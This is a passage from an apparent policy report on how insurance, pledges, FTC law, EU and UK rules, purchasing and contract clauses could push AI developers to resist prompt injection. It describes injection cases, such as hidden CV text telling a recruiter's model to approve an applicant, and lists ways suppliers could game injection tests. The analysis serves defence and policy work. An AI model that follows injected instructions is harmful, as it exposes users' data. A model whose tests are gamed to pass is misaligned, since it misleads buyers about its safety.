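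The evidence on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. American states introduced compulsory insurance for workplace injuries in the early twentieth century, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout and colleagues report that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, although technology also improved. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American states between 1970 and 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory, and estimated that wider coverage led to more traffic deaths because insured drivers took less care.

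The difference may be partly that a factory inspector can look for a missing guard on a machine, while a car insurer in those years couldn't watch its customers drive. An insurer can likewise inspect an agent's permissions before selling a policy, but a model's resistance to injection is harder to inspect. Compulsory insurance would therefore probably change how deployers configure their agents before it changed how developers train their models.

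A government would also have to decide what the policy must cover. If it allowed insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model, deployers could meet the requirement with policies that didn't cover losses from many injections. If it banned that exclusion, insurers worried about one flaw affecting thousands of customers might charge far more or stop selling, and deployers that couldn't find a policy would have to switch off their agents.

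## Security pledges, standards and binding rules

Insurance affects only the deployers that buy it. Governments can press developers more directly by asking for public pledges, publishing standards, passing binding rules or refusing to buy products that are too easy to hijack. The best-known pledge in software security is an American one from 2024.

### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure, announced its *Secure by Design Pledge* with 68 software companies. Each company promised a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. The pledge covers business software, including cloud services, so companies that sell access to a model could sign it.

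| Goal | What signers work towards | Bearing on prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-factor authentication | Getting more customers to use it | Little; a hijacked agent is already logged in |
| Default passwords | Reducing them | None |
| Classes of vulnerability | Reducing at least one class, which the company chooses | Some, if the company chooses injection |
| Security patches | Getting more customers to install them | Helps with agents that run on the customer's computer |
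| Disclosure policy | Letting the public test products, without legal threats | Helps if the policy treats injection as a flaw |
| CVE records | Issuing them for serious flaws that customers must patch or attackers are exploiting | Would not have covered EchoLeak |
| Evidence of intrusions | Giving customers useful logs | Could help a victim trace a leak to an injection |

EchoLeak fell outside the goal on CVEs because customers had nothing to patch and there was no sign that criminals had used it.

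Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were among the first 68 signers of CISA's Secure by Design pledge, according to Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge*. When CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies, it included Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The list had grown to 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

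Companies reported their own progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to posts by ten of them and warns that CISA neither enforces the pledge nor verifies that companies keep it. Others, such as the security company Sophos, published reports elsewhere. Bright Defense points out that signers can use different baselines and cover different products, so buyers can't easily compare them. (Bright Defense sells help with such comparisons.)

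Some signers made real changes. Amazon required more of its cloud customers to use multi-factor authentication, and the data company Snowflake said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Microsoft reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on security work for 11 months.

The pledge may have had little to do with this. Microsoft started its programme in November 2023, after Chinese hackers broke into its email service. Snowflake acted after criminals used stolen passwords to raid many of its customers' accounts in 2024. The pledge may have sped up some of this work, but nobody has compared signers with similar companies that didn't sign.

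Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that CISA had originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives resisted them. By then, all three senior advisers associated with the programme had left or were leaving. CISA said its approach would "evolve". The pledge has kept attracting signers, but CISA has less influence over AI policy than it might have expected. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House's new AI group does not include CISA.

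Two of the former advisers, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, started a nonprofit in November. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026), they argue that the software industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety. They now want to measure how secure software is and to change market forces and government policy.

### Reducing a class of flaw that has no complete fix

The pledge's third goal is the closest to prompt injection. Companies had to show a measurable reduction in at least one class of vulnerability across their products within a year, according to Security Magazine's *CISA announces Secure by Design pledges from leading tech providers*. CISA's first example is consistently using parameterised queries, which stop SQL injection.

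That reduction is easy to measure. If a company's code contains 2,000 database queries, 300 of them built by pasting in text from users, the company can replace those 300 and count down to zero. Even so, the software industry was slow to make this change. David C notes that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but few websites had dealt with the risk by around 2010, when attacks peaked.

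Prompt injection has no equivalent number to bring down to zero. CISA suggests tracking the root causes of a company's CVEs, but a model's general weakness to prompt injection rarely gets a CVE. A developer could promise a lower attack success rate. This is closer to what buyers care about, but the measured rate depends heavily on who chooses the attacks.

A company could instead count agents with unsafe designs. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let a stranger do. A company with 40 agents might find that 30 break the rule and promise to cut that number to ten within a year. Ordinary code can enforce the rule, so an auditor could check it without attacking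 the model.

This is probably the best reading of the goal for injection, but it has drawbacks. The count gives an agent that reads payroll files the same weight as one that sorts newsletters. Many useful agents also need to read a stranger's message and then consult private files to answer it. And the count measures restrictions around the model, so a developer could meet the target without making the model harder to fool.

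The pledge wouldn't oblige an AI developer to try any of this. Each signer chooses which class of vulnerability to address, and a developer choosing between SQL injection and prompt injection will sensibly choose SQL injection, which it knows how to fix.

### When a voluntary promise changes conduct

A promise is more likely to change what a company does if it has a measurable target, a deadline, someone outside the company to check, and a penalty for failure. Outsiders need the target and the deadline to tell whether the promise has been broken. Suppose keeping a promise costs $2 million, and breaking it would cost $3 million in lost contracts if anyone found out. If outsiders catch half of all broken promises, breaking this one costs $1.5 million on average, and a company that cares only about profit will break it. If they catch 80%, breaking it costs $2.4 million on average, and the same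 company will keep it.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum later described good practice for agents. In August 2026, OpenAI led an open letter on cyber defence that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*.

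| Commitment | Measurable target | Deadline | Outside checking | Cost for failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA pledge | Partly; the signer chooses how to measure | One year | None by CISA | None |
| White House commitments | No | No | None by the government | None |
| Frontier Model Forum's practices | No | No | None | None |
| Cyber defence letter | Three measures, no targets | No | None | None |

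The table covers only what each commitment provides for. Journalists and customers can still embarrass a company that breaks a commitment, but they need a clear breach to cite. The White House commitment on reporting vulnerabilities didn't specify whether prompt injections count as vulnerabilities, so a developer that closes a report as a "model safety issue" can claim it kept its promise.

The cyber defence letter is mostly about criminals who use AI and has little bearing on criminals who hijack someone else's agent, but one sentence in it could be useful to buyers. Rob Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, highlights its request that security companies measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. He suggests that customers ask each signer what share of its fixes failed a retest.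 A deployer could similarly ask a model's developer how many of the injections that researchers reported last year still work.

One explanation for the missing targets, from the Frontier Model Forum, is that many problems in agent security still lack standard tests. That is a fair reason not to promise a particular attack success rate, but it doesn't excuse the lack of simpler promises that anyone could check. For example, a developer could commit to accepting any report of an indirect injection that steals data, replying within 30 days and publishing the number of reports it rejects.

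Developers' system cards come closer to meeting the four conditions than their joint commitments do, because the cards contain measurements and outsiders such as Gray Swan do some of the testing. But the cards report results after the developer has finished the work. They don't commit the developer to reaching a particular rate by a particular date, so a developer that gets a bad result hasn't broken a commitment.

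### When a broken promise is illegal

In the United States, a company can break the law by failing to keep a voluntary promise to its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

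The hotel company Wyndham told guests that it protected their data with industry-standard practices. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole details of more than 619,000 payment cards, which led to over $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued, alleging that Wyndham had neglected basics such as firewalls and strong passwords. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the FTC could treat poor security as an unfair practice. Wyndham then settled, paying no fine but agreeing to 20 years of yearly outside audits.

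The test for unfairness is close to the economic definition of underinvestment, because it compares the harm from a practice with its benefits. It also fits the situation of people like the clinic's patient, who can't avoid a risk that somebody else chose. But the FTC would have to specify what the developer should have done. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without defining it. An order to make a model reasonably resistant to injection could fail for the same reason.

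Deception is easier to prove. Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC found it was 53% accurate, according to the law firm Benesch. A developer that advertised an agent as blocking 99% of injections would be in a similar position if attackers who adapted to its defenses got through half the time. Workado paid nothing, but when the FTC settled with Evolv over false claims about its AI security scanners, some schools won the right to cancel their contracts, according to Everything-PR. A right to cancel could worry a developer more than a small fine because it puts future revenue at risk.

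A developer may also be responsible for claims that its customers repeat. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes an FTC complaint against two small companies that supplied Cox Media Group with marketing material for a service called "Active Listening". The FTC alleged that the material misled Cox's customers, and that the two companies gave Cox the means to deceive them by supplying it. On that reasoning, a developer could be liable for giving deployers a misleading attack success rate to put in their brochures.

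The FTC has not yet brought a case over an agent's behaviour. Nair, in *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior*, counted at least 13 AI cases between September 2024 and August 2026, all of them about deceptive marketing. The agency has also largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* reports that it relied on the Trump administration's AI policy to do so. For now, the FTC is much more likely to act against a developer for lying about its model than for the model's weaknesses.

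Deception law gives developers another reason to be vague. A company that advertises a 1% attack success rate has to be able to defend the figure, but nobody can disprove a claim that an agent was "built with security in mind". The law therefore makes published figures more trustworthy but doesn't require developers to publish them.

### Rules and standards with current dates

Binding rules can reach a developer that promises nothing. The main ones are European, and none sets a maximum attack success rate.

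| Rule or standard | Status | Who should comply | Bearing on injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Makers of software that customers install or run | Covered as a security risk, but not by name |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mainly whoever builds the high-risk system | Must resist inputs that cause a model to make mistakes |
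| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The model's developer | Adversarial testing for large-scale risks |
| UK Software Security Code of Practice | Voluntary; published May 2025 | Companies that sell software to organisations | General testing and disclosure |
| UK AI security code and ETSI's TS 104 223 | Voluntary; both published in 2025 | Developers and operators of AI systems | Limits on permissions; testing |
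| NIST's frameworks | Voluntary; work on agents continues | Any organisation | General controls; research on hijacked agents |

Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a model depends on how customers get it. The European Commission published guidance in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that software usually falls outside the law if it runs remotely and users only access it. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a model that deployers reach only through an API.

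The law covers an agent that people install on a computer or phone. It also covers any remote processing the agent needs to work, if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it built. If a developer sells a desktop agent that depends on the developer's own hosted model, the law probably covers the model as part of that remote processing. If another company builds the app and rents the model, the law covers the app but probably not the model. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which describes an earlier draft of the guidance, reports that a general-purpose service from an outside supplier normally doesn't count as the manufacturer's own remote processing.

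An open-weight model is harder to classify. Free open-source software is mostly exempt if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it and the supplier doesn't use it to make money in some other way. Some developers release open-weight models under more restrictive licences, which may not qualify.

Manufacturers of covered products may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this rule could ban every agent, since every model is vulnerable to some injections. The Commission accepts that nobody can eliminate all risk, but Orrick reports that the Commission won't let a manufacturer judge the remaining risk by its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available defences aren't enough, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does, for example by removing an email agent's ability to write to strangers.

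This is stricter than the economic test for underinvestment. Suppose a restriction would prevent $1 million of theft a year but cost users $5 million in lost convenience. Society is better off without the restriction, but a regulator who ignored cost might still require it. On the other hand, the regulator wouldn't have to estimate losses that nobody has measured.

The guidance suits prompt injection better where it covers testing. Manufacturers have to keep reviewing whether new threats call for new tests, so repeating the same attacks every quarter wouldn't be enough. They must also support a product for at least five years unless people are likely to use it for less time. Developers replace models every few months, so how this rule applies will depend on whether regulators treat the app or the model inside it as the product.

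Since September, manufacturers have also had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. The duty would not have applied to EchoLeak, but if a criminal used an injection to steal files through an installed agent, the manufacturer could no longer keep the attack to itself for months. Breaches of the main security requirements, which apply from December 2027, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

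Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including through inputs meant to make a model fail. Prompt injection fits that description. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes as an attempt to simplify the rules.

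High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit decisions. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Article 15 would require the maker of that recruitment system to guard against such hidden instructions. An ordinary email assistant usually isn't high-risk, even though it may have access to far more private data.

Developers of the most powerful general models have separate duties to test them adversarially and protect them from cyberattack. These duties concern very large-scale risks, which might include a flaw that let one injection spread through millions of agents but wouldn't include the theft of one clinic's files. The security duty is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model itself.

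Under Britain's Software Security Code of Practice, companies should test software before release, publish a way to report flaws, and tell customers about serious incidents. The code doesn't mention prompt injection. Britain's separate code for AI security, which became the basis of a technical standard from the European standards body ETSI, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under that code, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs. David C organizes his advice on prompt injection around the ETSI standard, and he tells buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop injection altogether.

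In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security frameworks that many companies follow. The Frontier Model Forum thinks existing frameworks like these are still relevant to the systems around an agent, such as its network and file access, but weren't designed for the new problems that agents create. In January 2026 NIST's AI centre asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and the following month it started work on agent standards. NIST can't fine anyone, but its standards gain force when a regulator, court or customer adopts them, for example as the benchmark for a safe harbour.

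### Government purchasing

A government can get some of the effect of a law by refusing to buy products that don't meet its conditions. In August 2024 CISA published *Secure by Demand*, a guide with questions for software buyers to ask suppliers. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that require language models to be politically neutral. The government could also use these contracts to require resistance to prompt injection.

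Recent policy has moved the other way on security. In January 2026 the same office dropped a rule requiring software suppliers to certify that they used secure development practices, and left the decision to each agency. The government has also weakened its bargaining position by accepting very low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's access to their chatbots for $1. Losing a sale at that price would matter little to either company, although both presumably hoped for larger sales later.

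At normal prices, government purchasing could be a strong incentive. Suppose a developer would earn $8 million a year in profit from government sales, and meeting the government's requirement on prompt injection costs $5 million a year. The developer will do the work, and if that work is training the model, every other customer benefits for free. But if the developer can meet the requirement for $500,000 with a special government version that can't send anything outside the agency, it will choose that, and no other customer benefits. A government that wants to help other buyers should therefore set a requirement for the model as well as the product.

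### A contract clause and how to get round it

Private buyers can write their own conditions. A simple clause might read:

> Every three months, the supplier will make 1,000 prompt injection attempts against the agent. No more than 1% may succeed. If more succeed, the customer receives a 20% refund of that quarter's fees, and may end the contract if the agent fails again 60 days later.

This clause has a test, a threshold and a remedy. It also has a real advantage over a lawsuit, because the customer gets paid for a failed test and doesn't have to discover a theft or trace it to an injection. But a developer could pass the test without making the agent any safer:

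- **Easy attacks.** The supplier picks 900 attacks that never work and 100 good ones that succeed 8% of the time. Eight of the 1,000 succeed, so the agent passes at 0.8%. If each try is independent, a criminal who uses only the good attacks has a 71% chance of success within 15 tries.
- **One weak spot.** The supplier makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The agent resists everything in 99 of them and falls for all ten in the other. It passes at exactly 1%, though anyone who finds that scenario can hijack it every time.
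- **Repeated tests.** An agent with a true rate of 1.3% has about a one-in-four chance of passing by luck. A supplier that runs the test four times and reports the best result will pass about two-thirds of the time.
- **Constant approvals.** The agent asks the user to confirm every action during the test, and the supplier counts each request as a successful defence. Real users soon approve everything.
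- **A later change.** The supplier tests one model and then switches to a cheaper one. In *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, the British government advises that safeguards rarely transfer fully between model versions or vendors.

The supplier could also train the model on the attacks in the test. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that is now NIST's AI centre, tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while a new attack that the testers developed for that agent worked 81% of the time.

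A better clause would take most of these choices away from the supplier:

> An independent tester will attack the agent, set up as the customer uses it, in 50 scenarios the supplier has not seen, with up to 20 adaptive attempts in each. The tester will run the test once a quarter and after any change of model, and every result counts. The agent passes if attacks succeed in no more than two scenarios and it completes at least 90% of a set of ordinary tasks with no more approvals than the customer has agreed to. The supplier will disable any function that fails until it passes a new test.

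This threshold is demanding. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in one scenario out of 14, or between three and four out of 50. The clause's test would be easier to pass, though, because the tester would have a tenth as many tries per scenario and would attack the agent as the customer uses it, with any safeguards in place.

The agent's builder could still pass this version by restricting the agent's permissions, and that may be enough for the deployer. A buyer who also wants a model that better resists prompt injection would need a second test with those restrictions off.

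The refund also has to be large enough to influence the developer. On a contract worth $200,000 a year, 20% of a quarter's fees is $10,000, and no developer would retrain a model to save that. If 1,000 customers with similar contracts had the same clause, one failed test would cost the developer $10 million for that quarter. The customers could also share a tester, since few can afford 1,000 skilled attacks every three months on their own.
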